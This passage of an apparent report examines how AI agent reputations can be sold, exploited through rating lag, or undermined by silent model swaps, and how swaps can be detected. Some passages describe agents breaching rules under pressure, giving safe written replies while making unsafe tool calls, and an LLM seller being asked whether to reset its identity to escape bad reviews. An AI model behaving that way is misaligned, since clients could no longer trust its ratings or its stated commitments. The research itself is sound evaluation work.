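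Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, are more sceptical about trade itself. In their model, a successful firm captures the full value of its reputation when it sells, but earns smaller premiums while it is working. Because money later is worth less than money now, every firm is worse off than if nobody could sell. Trade also tends to discourage new firms from entering, and when entry is expensive, a ban on sales raises welfare. This last result may apply to AI agents, because although registering one is cheap, finding the first hundred clients who will rate an unknown agent could be expensive.

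A retiring owner can also sell a good reputation without keeping the sale secret. *Something to Prove* (Bar-Isaac, 2004) describes firms in which senior members work for the firm's reputation because they can later sell out to the juniors they hired. The juniors have already been doing some of the work, so clients may know something about their quality before they take over.

### Names that sell in full view

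Hakenes and Peitz modelled the sale of doctors' practices in Germany, where patients see that there is a new doctor but not what the doctor paid. Regulation fixes fees, so a good reputation raises a doctor's income by attracting privately insured patients, for whom doctors can charge more. Patients discover whether a doctor is good after one treatment, and private patients leave a bad one. A bad doctor who buys a good practice therefore has its private patients for one period, while a good doctor can keep such patients for a whole career.

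This lets the price do the sorting. A bad doctor stays away if the price T satisfies

T ≥ (χ_G − χ_B)(f_H − f_L)

where χ_G and χ_B are the shares of private patients at good and bad practices, and f_H and f_L are the fees for private and other patients. Take two practices with 1,000 patients each, 30 per cent private at the good one and 10 per cent at the bad one, and suppose a private patient brings in €100 more per period. A price of €20,000 wipes out the bad doctor's gain. The good doctor earns the extra €20,000 again in every later period, and can eventually resell the practice, so the price is worth paying. Patients who stay after a sale are right to do so.

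In practice, some leave anyway. About 30 per cent of privately insured patients switch after a change of owner, according to a German guide for doctors cited by Hakenes and Peitz.

Deb (2012), in *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names*, reached a similar conclusion for names in general. Clients may keep trusting a name after seeing it sold, and competent firms can set themselves apart by buying valuable names. Deb (2008) treats the subject more fully in *Essays in Economic Theory*, beginning with familiar cases such as Lenovo's purchase of the ThinkPad name from IBM. Laptop buyers knew about that sale and apparently kept buying ThinkPads.

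In Deb's model, every firm lasts one period and must choose a name on entry, so clients know that every name has a new owner. Competent firms can work hard, at a cost, and then usually succeed, while incompetent firms always fail. A valuable name keeps its standing after a success and loses it after a failure, so the hope of reselling it gives even a short-lived firm a reason to work hard.

The separation is only partial, though. With two grades of name and fixed rules for how names gain and lose standing, only incompetent firms use cheap names, but some incompetent firms also buy valuable ones. If half the firms are competent and hard work succeeds 90 per cent of the time, Deb's formulas imply that 45 per cent of the incompetent firms hold valuable names. A client who sees a valuable name then faces a competent firm about 69 per cent of the time, which is better than the 50 per cent chance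 of picking one at random but far below 99.7 per cent. The rules are also peculiar because, unlike any average of ratings, they make a cheap name valuable again after a failure, as if it had served a one-period suspension.

Deb also finds equilibria in which only competent firms buy the most expensive names. These require either a third grade of name or some randomness in how names gain and lose standing, and those that rely on randomness break down if clients can see a name's full history. Agent registries publish histories, so this finding, though more reassuring than the earlier one, is less likely to hold for them.

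The disagreement with Tadelis is largely about what clients expect of a buyer when they can see that a name has been sold. The name keeps its premium, and competent firms have a reason to buy it, if clients expect the buyer to be competent. If they expect an average firm, the premium disappears and the market for names can collapse. In an extension of the model, Deb gives examples of visible sales helping clients, hurting them and making no difference.

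### How far the theory fits agents

These models describe firms, so applying them to AI agents requires inference. The main difficulty is that both kinds of model apply to agents, because the seller can choose whether the sale is visible. A token transfer is as visible as a new doctor, while the sale of a key or a company is as hidden as the sales in Tadelis's market.

That choice probably depends on how clients treat visible sales. In the worked example, a job done under a visibly sold name earns $1.40 if clients treat the name as new, compared with $1.72 if the sale stays hidden. A secret sale lets Ines and the buyer share the extra 32 cents a job, minus an allowance for the risk that she keeps a copy of the key. A marketplace that marked down every transferred token would therefore encourage the sales that are hardest to detect.

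Hiding token transfers would be a poor solution, and it is hardly possible on a public ledger. Tadelis argues that secrecy benefits society as a whole, but even that benefit is uncertain when many sellers are bad. The importer deciding where to send a year's invoices is better off knowing about a sale. Ines could keep most of her incentive under open sales if clients could confirm that the buyer was still running the system that earned the ratings.

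The reassuring result about doctors may not carry over to AI agents, because agent ratings are public. Hakenes and Peitz assume that patients know only their own doctor. They warn that if reputations were public, patients could coordinate on pessimistic beliefs, such as the belief that bad doctors always buy the good practices. Similarly, if clients came to believe that cheats buy the best agent names, good buyers would have no reason to pay for one, and the belief could prove correct.

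Sorting by price also requires clients to notice bad work quickly. A patient in the model can recognize it after one visit, but an importer may never learn that Tallyman missed an overcharge. Hakenes and Peitz expect their results to hold if clients detect poor quality often enough. Clients seem unlikely to do that for audits, legal research and other work they buy because they can't easily check it themselves.

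Fast resale also makes it harder for price to deter bad buyers. In one version of the doctors' model, buyers see a practice's patients but not the selling doctor's quality. A bad doctor who has to retire after one period can then resell at the full price before the private patients leave. If the chance of this is δ, the price needed to deter bad buyers is 1/(1 − δ) times as high, or twice as high when δ is 0.5 and ten times as high when δ is 0.9. Doctors in the model sell only when they retire, but token holders can sell at any time, and no price would deter a cheat who could always resell before the bad ratings arrived.

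Owners can also produce names in bulk. A bad agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ten successes in a row, so someone who ran 1,024 bad agents could expect about one perfect record to sell. The worked example starts from even odds that an agent is good, which is reasonable if each seller has one name. If bad agents instead outnumber good ones by 100 to 1, ten straight successes leave only a 78 per cent chance that the agent is good, even if the name has not been sold.

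The assumption that a seller's type stays fixed fits agents worst. *Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) distinguishes hidden information, such as a consultant's talent, from hidden action, such as whether the consultant works hard. An agent's model is like talent in that it limits how well the agent can do the job, but like effort in that it is easy to change, since the operator can swap it in minutes. A buyer with no skill can rent the same model as Ines, and a buyer who starts with a good model can switch to a worse one next week. Even if the price of a name keeps out people who can't do good work, it can't commit a buyer to keep doing good work.

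The formula for unseen sales also applies to silent swaps, with little change. Let s be the chance that the configuration has changed since the ratings were given, whether or not the name was sold, and let b be the chance that the new configuration is good. If operators swap mainly to save money, b may well be below one half. If s and b are both one fifth, expected success falls to 83.5 per cent, and an owner who has kept the same good model loses about 13 cents on every $2 job.

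## When it pays to spend a reputation rather than keep it

How much a buyer can make by running down a good name depends on how slowly its average falls. Take an agent that reviews contracts and has 400 ratings averaging 96. Its new owner switches to a cheaper model whose work earns 40 a job, and clients hire any agent that scores at least 90. If the agent has n old ratings with an average of A, its new work earns b, and the cut-off is T, the average falls to the cut-off after

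k = n(A − T) / (T − b)

jobs. Here that is 400 × 6 / 50, or 48, and the 49th bad job takes the score below 90. The delay grows in proportion to n, so an agent that began with 2,400 ratings would fall below 90 only after 289 bad jobs.

Suppose the cheaper model saves $5 a job and the fee only just covered the cost of the better one, so the saving is the whole profit. The 49 jobs then yield $245. A buyer who planned only to use up the name's reputation and then abandon it would pay at most $245 for the name with the shorter record, or $1,445 for the one with 2,400 ratings. If each job already made a profit of $1 before the swap, the limit for the shorter record would be $294.

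These figures assume that clients rate every job, and that demand holds steady until the score crosses 90 and then disappears. If only one client in four leaves a rating, the buyer gets 196 jobs and $980. If some clients read the latest reviews, or start leaving when the score slips from 96 to 93, the buyer gets less.

The calculations also assume that every job is worth the same. *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (2011) uses the term "reputation lag" for cheating before the score reacts. It also describes a "value imbalance" attack, in which a seller earns a good score on many cheap jobs and cheats on a few expensive ones. One large theft could bring in far more than $245 and add only one bad rating. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that if a buying program turns a score directly into a payment decision, it may put any amount of money at risk, because the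 reputation mechanism doesn't limit the amount.

A smaller drop in quality takes much longer to show. If the new model earned 85 a job instead of 40, the agent with 400 ratings would stay at 90 or above for 480 jobs, and if it earned 91, the score would never fall below 90. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024) tested a reputation scheme for chip suppliers against a similarly subtle decline. Simulated suppliers had one defect in every 1,000 for 500,000 transactions, and then 1.5 or 2. The scheme eventually corrected their scores, but a client hiring an agent for a year's invoices will never have that many records.

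### Giving more weight to recent ratings

The obvious fix is to average only the latest ratings. If every earlier job earned 96, an average over the last 20 falls to 90.4 after two bad jobs and 87.6 after three. The buyer who hoped to use up the name's reputation would make $15, no matter how many ratings the name had.

But short windows are noisy. Suppose an honest agent earns 100 on 92 per cent of its jobs and 50 on the rest, which also averages 96. By chance, its average over 20 jobs will fall below 90 about 1.8 per cent of the time, while its average over 400 jobs practically never will. *Mathematical Modeling of Product Rating* (2013) estimated that hotels, products and sellers on the large review sites need at least hundreds of ratings for a reliable majority verdict, and that nearly all of them would need more than 800 if the site averaged the scores.

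Short windows are also easier to manipulate. An agent whose last 20 ratings were all 40 could get back above 90 with 17 top ratings, real or bought, no matter how bad its earlier record was. With a plain average, an agent with 1,000 ratings of 40 would need 5,000 top ratings to reach 90. Many agents have so few ratings that even a plain average behaves like a short window. *AgentValve* reports that one top rating lifted the median rated agent above 90 on every blockchain studied.

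The length of the window also affects when bad work hurts a seller. One rating of 40 among 96s lowers a 20-job average by 2.8 points for 20 jobs, and a 200-job average by 0.28 points for 200 jobs. The total is 56 points either way, but a seller who plans to leave next week escapes most of the penalty under the longer window. *Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces* found, in a fuller model, that counting more past transactions tends to make patient sellers more truthful but high-quality sellers less so. No single window suits every seller, and someone who buys an identity without caring about the future will cheat under any window, though a short one limits how much they gain.

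A smoother method keeps the whole record but lets old ratings fade:

new score = (1 − λ) × old score + λ × latest rating

The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and the number of old ratings no longer affects how quickly the score falls. Our contract reviewer's score drops from 96 to below 90 after three bad jobs if λ is 0.05, and after 12 if λ is 0.01.

### Honest work or one theft

Gatta and colleagues use this fading average in their model of an agent that can cheat and start again. They express their two dimensions of reputation as numbers between 0 and 1: F for the level of the score, and M for the maturity of the record behind it, with recent evidence counting most. (This M is not the language model M used earlier.) F and M determine v(F, M), the value of the business that clients entrust to the agent in each period. A perfect score with no history brings in no business, and neither does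 a long history of terrible ratings. Raising the score attracts more extra business when the record is mature.

In each period the operator chooses between two courses:

- Honest work earns a fee f on each dollar of business. The operator also chooses how much to spend on quality, at a cost c, and better quality improves future ratings.
- A one-shot deviation takes a share θ of the business, where θ is larger than f. The operator then pays a restart cost r and continues from a damaged reputation.

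The restart cost includes the expense of winning clients again. Leaving stakes aside for the moment, cheating pays when

(θ − f)v + c − r > β(V_keep − V_restart)

The left side is the immediate gain, which is what the operator can take beyond the honest fee, plus what it saves by spending less on quality, minus the restart cost. The right side is the future loss. V_keep is the value of continuing with the reputation intact, V_restart is the value of continuing with the damaged one, and β is how much a dollar in the next period is worth today. Both sides can grow with reputation, since an agent with more business gives its operator more to steal now and more to lose later.

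The paper gets a sharper answer by letting the update rates shrink towards zero, so that reputation hardly moves from one period to the next. The choice is then between two sums, where v₀ is the business a restarted agent attracts:

- honest work forever: f v / (1 − β)
- one theft, then honest work: θv − r + βf v₀ / (1 − β)

Suppose Tallyman also pays the invoices it approves, and that the best possible reputation would bring it $10,000 of clients' money a month. The paper's baseline values then become a 6 per cent fee, a 70 per cent haul from cheating, a $500 restart cost and $100 a month of business after a restart. The table applies the formulas to these values. The last row adds a stake, a deposit the operator loses for cheating, with an assumed monthly cost of 3 per cent of the deposit for tying it up.

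| Business a month | β | Stake | Honest work is worth | Cheating and restarting is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 0.90 | None | $2,400 | $2,354 |
| $8,000 | 0.90 | None | $4,800 | $5,154 |
| $8,000 | 0.95 | None | $9,600 | $5,214 |
| $8,000 | 0.90 | 10% of business | $4,560 | $4,351 |

With β at 0.90 and no stake, the agent with $4,000 a month stays honest and the one with $8,000 cheats. The threshold is $4,460. Under the paper's demand formula, v = √(FM), an agent with a level of 0.96 crosses it once its maturity exceeds about 0.21. Clients would normally trust an agent with more money because of its longer record.

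When a reputation changes slowly, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation if θ is greater than f / (1 − β) and shrinks with it if θ is smaller. That threshold is the present value of the honest fees on a dollar of monthly business, starting this month and continuing forever. In the example, it is 60 cents when β is 0.90, less than the 70 cents a theft would take, but $1.20 when β is 0.95. Gatta and colleagues note that β is closer to 1 when clients arrive more often, so an agent that gets a few large jobs a year would be more tempted to cheat than one with a steady stream of similar work.

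The analytical result holds only for slow updates and for agents not too close to the dividing line, so the paper also solves the full problem numerically, on a grid of 300 levels by 300 maturities. With both update rates at 0.001, the computed boundary between honesty and cheating nearly matches the formula's. The two boundaries differ more as the rates rise through 0.01 and 0.1 to 0.2, and more reputation may then increase temptation in one part of the grid and reduce it in another.

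The computer results also compare agents that must restart under a new identity after cheating with agents that keep the old one. Cheating is generally the best choice over a smaller part of the grid when a restart is compulsory, because agents that keep their identity benefit from the same lag that protects a buyer who strips a name. With λ at 0.01, a single rating of zero after a theft lowers a score of 96 only to about 95, and the record keeps its maturity.

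Giving recent jobs more weight makes a bought name less profitable to exploit, but it also makes a ruined one easier to replace. An agent that restarts at the paper's reset value of 1 out of 100 and then scores 96 on every job needs 275 jobs to get back to 90 when λ is 0.01, but only 54 when λ is 0.05. Its maturity would have to recover too.

All of this assumes that the operator calculates whether spending a reputation pays. Software agents acting on their own may not, and researchers have begun asking them. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), a framework for simulating online shops run by language models, includes an interview question asking a seller with many bad reviews whether it will use an option to reset its identity.

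### Stakes deter theft but can lower quality

A stake adds a direct cost to cheating because an operator who cheats forfeits it, a penalty blockchain developers call slashing. In the model, the stake is a fixed share of the business the agent handles. With β at 0.90, the formulas imply that a stake of about 8 per cent would stop Tallyman's operator from cheating and restarting at any volume up to $10,000 a month. Deterring an operator who gave no weight to the future would take a stake of about 61 per cent.

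The stake also costs honest operators money. At 10 per cent, the operator with $8,000 of business a month locks up $800 and forgoes the $24 a month that money could have earned elsewhere. In the model, if the cost of locked money per period is above 1 − β, raising the stake can make cheating more tempting for an agent with a lot of business. In the slow-update limit, however, raising the stake never makes an otherwise honest agent cheat, as long as the cost of the stake stays below the fee. Gatta and colleagues suggest paying interest on stakes, or taking them in assets with few other uses.

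The paper also proves that a larger stake never increases the quality an honest operator chooses to provide, and may reduce it. Since the stake makes each dollar of business less profitable, the operator has less reason to spend on earning the good ratings that bring in more business. The proof assumes that the agent never cheats and that its maturity grows independently of its score. Under the same assumptions, quality tends to rise with maturity and to fall as the score rises, because a high score leaves little to gain. The paper therefore recommends the smallest stake that still prevents cheating.

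The paper's measure of quality includes computing resources and technical standards, so silently swapping in a cheaper model that does worse work counts as a cut in quality rather than a theft, and does not trigger forfeiture. In the paper's model, a marketplace that raised its stakes to stop agents from running off with clients' money could push honest operators towards cheaper AI models. In the extreme case where the score updates so slowly that ratings no longer move it, an "honest" operator does best by spending nothing on quality.

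Forfeiture also depends on somebody noticing the cheating, which the model assumes will happen. And a stake doesn't deter someone who has stolen the keys, since the money at risk belongs to Ines.

### What a sale adds

In Gatta and colleagues' model, an owner can spend a reputation only by cheating, and then loses it. They do not model the sale of an identity, so the rest of this argument extends their model to include it.

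Suppose Tallyman handles $8,000 a month and β is 0.90, so that honest work is worth $4,800 to Ines. Cheating once and leaving the market would bring in $5,600, with no restart cost. But Aalto Accounts is a registered company, and she expects lawsuits would cost her $3,000. That leaves $2,600, so she stays honest. An anonymous buyer abroad doesn't have to worry about lawsuits and could pay up to $5,600 for Tallyman in order to cheat its clients. Any price between $4,800 and $5,600 makes both Ines and the buyer better off, while the clients lose $5,600.

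Ines stayed honest because she could be taken to court, but that stops protecting clients once she sells, even if she never cheats and doesn't know what the buyer plans to do. A buyer who planned to run Tallyman honestly, with the same β, would offer no more than $4,800 and be outbid by the cheat. If β were 0.95, the honest buyer could offer up to $9,600 and would win easily.

A stake also helps against this if the buyer has to post one, but it has to be larger. At 10 per cent, the cheat would net only $4,800 after losing the stake, but that is still more than the $4,560 Tallyman would be worth to Ines, so they could agree on a price. The gap closes when the stake reaches one seventh of the business, about 14 per cent. The 8 per cent that would stop an owner from cheating and restarting is too little here, because a buyer who intends to disappear never pays the restart cost.

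The same reasoning applies to a model swap, where the sums are smaller. The contract reviewer with 400 ratings and a profit of $1 a job is worth at most $294 to a buyer who strips it. An owner who expects more than 294 further jobs should turn that buyer down (ignoring any discount for later income), but one who was about to close anyway would gain by accepting. If the marketplace counted only the last 20 ratings, that buyer's best offer would fall to $18. The retiring owner would also have little to sell to anyone else, since a newcomer doing equally good work could match the old name's score after 20 jobs.

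A market in names also limits how much a cheat can lose. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* points out that if a seller can reset its identity, the penalty for bad conduct cannot exceed the cost of the reset, however much the lost reputation was worth. Where established names are for sale, resetting costs at most the price of a comparable name. If a name that attracts $8,000 a month sells for $5,000, an operator who has just taken $5,600 from Tallyman's clients can buy it and still be $600 ahead.

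## Experiments on what changes when the owner or the model changes

The calculations for a buyer who exploits a purchased reputation depend on the assumptions that people will pay for a record they did not earn and that an agent's work changes when someone replaces its model. Researchers have tested the first assumption on human players and the second on language models.

### People who could buy a good name

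The human experiments use the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each does better by cheating a partner who cooperates. Over many rounds, a record of cooperation becomes valuable. When players in a laboratory could buy and sell reputations, they paid more for a good one in versions of the game where it was worth more. Trade raised overall cooperation in some versions and lowered it in others. Economic theory is similarly divided on whether trading reputations encourages cooperation.

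A field test on eBay measured the value of a seller's name by keeping the seller and the goods the same. An established dealer sold matched batches of vintage postcards, some under his usual name and some under new names. Buyers were willing to pay more under his usual name, and the difference was 8.1 per cent of the selling price. In a companion test, one or two bad ratings made no difference to what buyers would pay a fairly new seller, which suggests that the first complaints may not warn later clients.

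Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini (2016), in *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure*, let players pay to look more cooperative than they had been. Unlike in a sale, nobody gives up the reputation, but a partner who relies on the record can be misled in the same way. Overall cooperation hardly changed, so a platform that monitored only the total would have missed that dishonest players were deceiving honest ones and profiting at their expense. The simulation in *Cooperation on dynamic networks within an uncertain reputation environment* produced a similar pattern in larger groups and over longer periods, but it adds only limited support because it was calibrated to the experiment's results.

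In these games, a player with a bought reputation does harm by choosing to cheat, but the buyer of an agent can do harm even without intending to cheat, by running the agent on a model that handles the same instructions less well.

### The same persona on three models

Kang and colleagues wrote a persona and a short memory for an office assistant and gave the same text to GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, three open-weight models whose files anyone can download. The persona described rules as non-negotiable. The memory recorded three occasions when the assistant had resisted pressure, including one when a manager asked it to skip a verification step.

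The test consisted of 96 multiple-choice items from PACT, a benchmark of rule-following under pressure. The items came from one scenario in each of 12 regulated fields. Each scenario appeared with four kinds of pressure (none, urgency, a manager's insistence, and an argument that the rule did not apply) and in two forms, with the rules alone or with an added instruction to comply. A run had three steps:

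1. Before seeing the scenario, the agent explained how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure.
2. It read the scenario and chose an option.
3. It answered again after a challenge to its choice.

A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the first answer from 1 to 5 for commitment and compared the final choice with a list of compliant options. The researchers ran each item five times in each of four conditions: with the persona and memory, with the same text in a fresh session, without the persona and memory, and with a note about a recent infrastructure change. They did this with three models, for a total of 5,760 runs.

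The fresh session is the control, and the table compares these reloads with the swaps.

| Change | Shift in compliance, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GLM reloaded | −0.5 | −3.4 to 2.3 |
| Gemma reloaded | −0.8 | −2.5 to 0.8 |
| DeepSeek reloaded | 0.2 | −2.9 to 3.1 |
| GLM replaced by Gemma | 3.3 | 0.7 to 6.2 |
| DeepSeek replaced by Gemma | 2.5 | 0.1 to 5.3 |
| GLM replaced by DeepSeek | 0.7 | −1.8 to 3.5 |

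The agent broke the rules in 2.9 per cent of runs on Gemma and 6.2 per cent on GLM. Moving it from Gemma to GLM therefore lowered compliance by only 3.3 percentage points but more than doubled the breaches. A swap in the opposite direction reverses the change. If the importer relies on Tallyman never to approve a charge without a matching contract clause, the number of breaches matters more than the small change in compliance.

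The statistical evidence for the swaps is fairly weak. Kang and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, which raises the odds that at least one difference looks real by chance. Judging by the intervals, a standard correction for three comparisons would make the GLM–Gemma difference borderline and the DeepSeek–Gemma difference not significant.

The result for GLM and DeepSeek does not show that the two are interchangeable either. Its interval extends to 3.5 points, more than both of the differences that the researchers counted as drift. Outcomes on individual jobs can also differ when the averages are similar. GLM broke the rules in 6.2 per cent of runs and DeepSeek in 5.5 per cent. If those breaches fell on entirely different jobs, a swap would change the outcome of almost 12 jobs in 100, while the average would change by only 0.7 points.

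The clearest result is that adding the persona and memory raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 percentage points, with an interval from 3.3 to 8.7, but made no measurable difference to GLM or DeepSeek. Gemma's gain was largest, at 10 points, when the user argued that the rule did not apply. Gemma had the lowest compliance rate of the three models without the added text, at 91.2 per cent, and the highest with it. An operator who chose a replacement by comparing models without the agent's own instructions could therefore pick the wrong one. An agent's good ratings might also depend heavily on instructions that have little effect on the next model.

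The extra note told the agent that its identity and values were unchanged and asked it to correct any drift. The note had no measurable effect on any of the three models.

These results come from one benchmark, one persona and 12 underlying scenarios. Every model complied in more than 93 per cent of runs with the persona, which leaves little room for large differences. The researchers excluded 80 final answers that the judge could not classify, 60 of them from GLM. Counting all 60 GLM answers as compliant would narrow its gap with Gemma by less than half a point. The multiple-choice format may be a bigger limitation because, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge, it can miss differences in how an agent goes about a task.

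### Why asking the agent is no test

An importer who suspected a swap might ask Tallyman whether it still refuses charges that the contract doesn't support. In the experiment, every model gave a strong commitment to the rules in every run, even without the persona. Average scores ranged from 4.90 to 4.98 out of 5. The scores ranked the three models in the same order as their conduct, but that would happen by chance one time in six. A client could also hardly act on a difference of a few hundredths of a point.

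All the agents promised to comply, so their promises couldn't be used to identify the runs in which they later broke the rules. Kang and colleagues suggest that a more specific question, such as asking the agent to recall the policy for a given situation, might separate the models better, but they didn't try one.

For agents that use tools, even a good written answer to the actual task may not show that the agent will act safely. Kang and colleagues cite Cartagena and Teixeira's tests of six leading models in six fields, in which safe text did not ensure safe tool calls. If Tallyman could also make payments, it might decline a charge in its written reply but approve it in its call to the payment software. Kang and colleagues also cite Zhao and colleagues' analysis of 345,000 agent runs on 80 models, which found only a weak correlation between how models described their traits and how they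 behaved.

An agent's honest answer can also leave out part of its identity. *Identity Is More Than Recall* tested 16 invented identities on three versions of GPT-5.6. Each identity included a name, a mission, some values and a "parent", the identity that came directly before it. The agents named the parent in all 48 cases when asked for it, but in only one of 48 when asked for four sentences about who they were, where they came from and what they were there to do.

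The agents' files contained the information throughout. In a follow-up with eight of the identities, the number of answers that included three key identifiers together rose from zero to seven when the question specified what to include. So a client who asks an agent to describe itself may not hear about a predecessor that the agent would have named if asked. The benchmark installed each identity separately on each model and did not follow one agent through a change, so it cannot show whether swaps make such omissions more common.

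The researchers also gave identical answers to two AI judges, and Claude's marks were on average 12.5 percentage points lower than GPT-6 Astra's. Kang and colleagues used the same judge throughout, which keeps the scale constant but doesn't rule out a bias towards one model's style. The difference between judges also means that an agent's score could shift because its clients now use a different model to rate it.

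### When one model inherits another's notes

Kang and colleagues wrote the assistant's memory themselves. A working agent's memory is usually less tidy, and the model being replaced may have written much of it. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested what happens when a second model takes over such a memory.

The experiment used 48 scripted work histories and 160 questions about each. The answers were random codes, so a model could get them only from the memory, not from its training. Two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each made two kinds of memory from the histories. One was free-form notes, in which the model decided what to keep and how to phrase it. The other was a set of records in a fixed format, such as a project, the word "deadline" and a date. Each model then answered questions from its own memory and from the other's.

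The table arranges the results as a client would experience them, before and after the operator changes the model.

| Memory | Written by | Accuracy before the swap | Accuracy after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Llama | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 47.5% |
| Fixed records | Llama | 84.6% | 98.8% |
| Fixed records | Qwen | 98.8% | 84.5% |

With notes, accuracy depended mostly on which model had written them. Qwen did better than Llama when each used its own notes, but an operator who upgraded from Llama to Qwen and kept the old notes would have made the agent slightly less accurate. Goyal and Ray compare each model's accuracy with inherited notes to its accuracy with its own. Qwen scored 13.3 points lower with Llama's notes, and Llama scored 9.9 points higher with Qwen's.

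The two effects nearly cancel, so the average across both directions was close to zero. Two of the four tests the researchers had planned in advance failed for this reason. They had predicted that agents with notes would lose more than five points on average after a swap, and that these agents would lose at least five points more than agents with fixed records.

With fixed records, by contrast, it made almost no difference which model had filled them in, and Goyal and Ray conclude that this format transfers reliably. But a client would still have seen accuracy rise or fall by 14 points after a swap, because the new model was better or worse at using the same records. Ratings from before a swap can therefore be a poor guide to the agent's later accuracy, even when its memory transfers perfectly.

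Goyal and Ray attribute about 80 per cent of the shortfall in accuracy with notes to the stage when the model writes them. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6 per cent of the evidence that the questions required, and Llama's kept 64.5 per cent. Goyal and Ray also partly tested rewriting the notes in the new model's style, but this recovered nothing.

A new model can restore what the old model left out of its notes only if someone kept the original history. No repair that used only those notes brought the new model to 90 per cent of the accuracy it achieved with its own notes. With the full history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about 76 cents. Llama never reached it because it ran out of output space before finishing.

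This affects sales too. Ines might sell Tallyman's notes on suppliers but withhold the invoices they were based on, perhaps because her clients had sent those in confidence. The buyer could then copy the notes exactly but would have no way to repair them for a new model.

Changing another part of an agent's software can have as large an effect as changing its model. Many agents search a store of old text with an embedding model, which converts passages into lists of numbers so that software can find similar ones. Goyal and Ray upgraded the embedding model without changing the language model. Accuracy rose by 11.9 points when they reconverted the whole store, but by only 5 when they left half of it in the old form. The half-finished upgrade caused no error message because both versions of the embedding model produce lists of the same length.

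These effect sizes come from only one pair of small models and an artificial task. Goyal and Ray designed the fixed records around the kinds of event in the histories they used, which gave that format an advantage it might not have with messier work. The agent also read the records differently from the notes, so format alone doesn't explain the large gap between the two.

### How far an old rating carries

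None of these experiments supports discarding a rating as soon as the model changes. In Kang and colleagues' test, the compliance rate on one model predicted the rate on another to within about three points. In Goyal and Ray's test, the error was less than four points with notes and about 14 with fixed records. One plausible reason for the difference is that all three of Kang and colleagues' models were good at the task, while Llama and Qwen differed a lot in how well they used the records. If so, old ratings are most reliable for easy work that most current models do well, and least reliable for hard work, where clients have the most reason to look for a proven agent.

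Ratings would also be slow to show a shift of the size that Kang and colleagues measured. Suppose clients give 100 for a job that follows the rules and 0 for a breach, and an agent with 1,900 ratings switches from Gemma to GLM. After another 100 jobs, its overall average would fall by less than 0.2 points. An observer who knew the old breach rate exactly and checked every job would need about 210 jobs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, while accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

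The operator can find out much sooner by running the old and new versions on the same jobs before making the change. Kang and colleagues recommend testing under realistic pressure and scoring what the agent does. Goyal and Ray's results suggest testing with the agent's real memory and in the direction of the planned swap, since a good result in one direction is weak evidence about the other. Small shifts take many runs to detect. With 480 runs of each version, Kang and colleagues' reload comparisons still had margins of up to about three points either way.

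An operator won't know to run such a test after a silent vendor update like those Chen, Zaharia and Zou found in 2023. A client such as the importer is in an even weaker position, because it would have to work out from Tallyman's answers alone whether there had been a swap. The researchers in these experiments knew which model they were running and when they had replaced it.

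## Tests that tell whether the model has been swapped

To find out whether Ines has replaced Tallyman's model, the importer needs a test that works from the outside. Researchers have built many such tests, but nearly all are for direct access to a language model through an API, which is a simpler product than an agent. An API lets one program send text to another and get text back. Many customers buy API access from resellers, also called relays or gateways, which could pass requests to a cheaper model than the one they advertise. Ines might buy access to Tallyman's model this way herself.

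In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) state the problem as a choice between two hypotheses. Let P_named(y | x) be the probability that the named model gives reply y to request x, and P_served(y | x) the same probability for whatever is actually running.

- H₀, honest service: P_served = P_named for every request
- H₁, substitution: P_served ≠ P_named for at least some requests

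The client sees only the model's replies, not the probabilities behind them, and an unchanged model can answer the same request differently. A test can therefore raise a false alarm about a service that hasn't swapped its model, or miss a real swap. A test's power is the share of real swaps it catches. A test with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and a power of 5 per cent is no better than flagging services at random.

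### From asking its name to reading its probabilities

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Many models can give their family name and developer, which may expose a crude swap. But a model can also be swapped for a quantised copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely and so costs less to run. When Cai and colleagues asked models about their size or precision, fewer than 5 per cent of the answers were right. Answers about names also became much less accurate when a hidden instruction told the model that it was LLaMA, made by Meta. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) leaves such questions out of its test for this reason. An agent's persona can have the same effect without any intent to deceive, since a model instructed to act as Tallyman will probably give its name as Tallyman.

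A text classifier is a program that learns to recognise a model's style from labelled samples. In earlier work cited by Cai and colleagues, classifiers told different models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy, and larger from smaller models in the same series with about 80 per cent. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 samples per version to tell four models from their quantised copies. Accuracy stayed between 49 and 52 per cent, about the same as guessing.

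Instead of judging single replies, a client can send the same request many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compare the two patterns. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, have models choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, because models have different favourites even when the task is to choose at random. Suppose the trusted copy picks the number 7 in 30 of 50 tries and the suspect service picks it in 12. If both ran the same model, the best estimate would be 21 each. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared gaps between the actual and expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

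χ² = 2 × 9²/21 + 2 × 9²/29 ≈ 13.3

Two samples from the same model would differ this much only about three times in 10,000. Miao and colleagues combine five such questions in a test of 250 requests, which cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents for the four models they priced. In all 240 pairings of 16 models, the average result clearly indicated a swap, but none of the 16 was a quantised copy of another.

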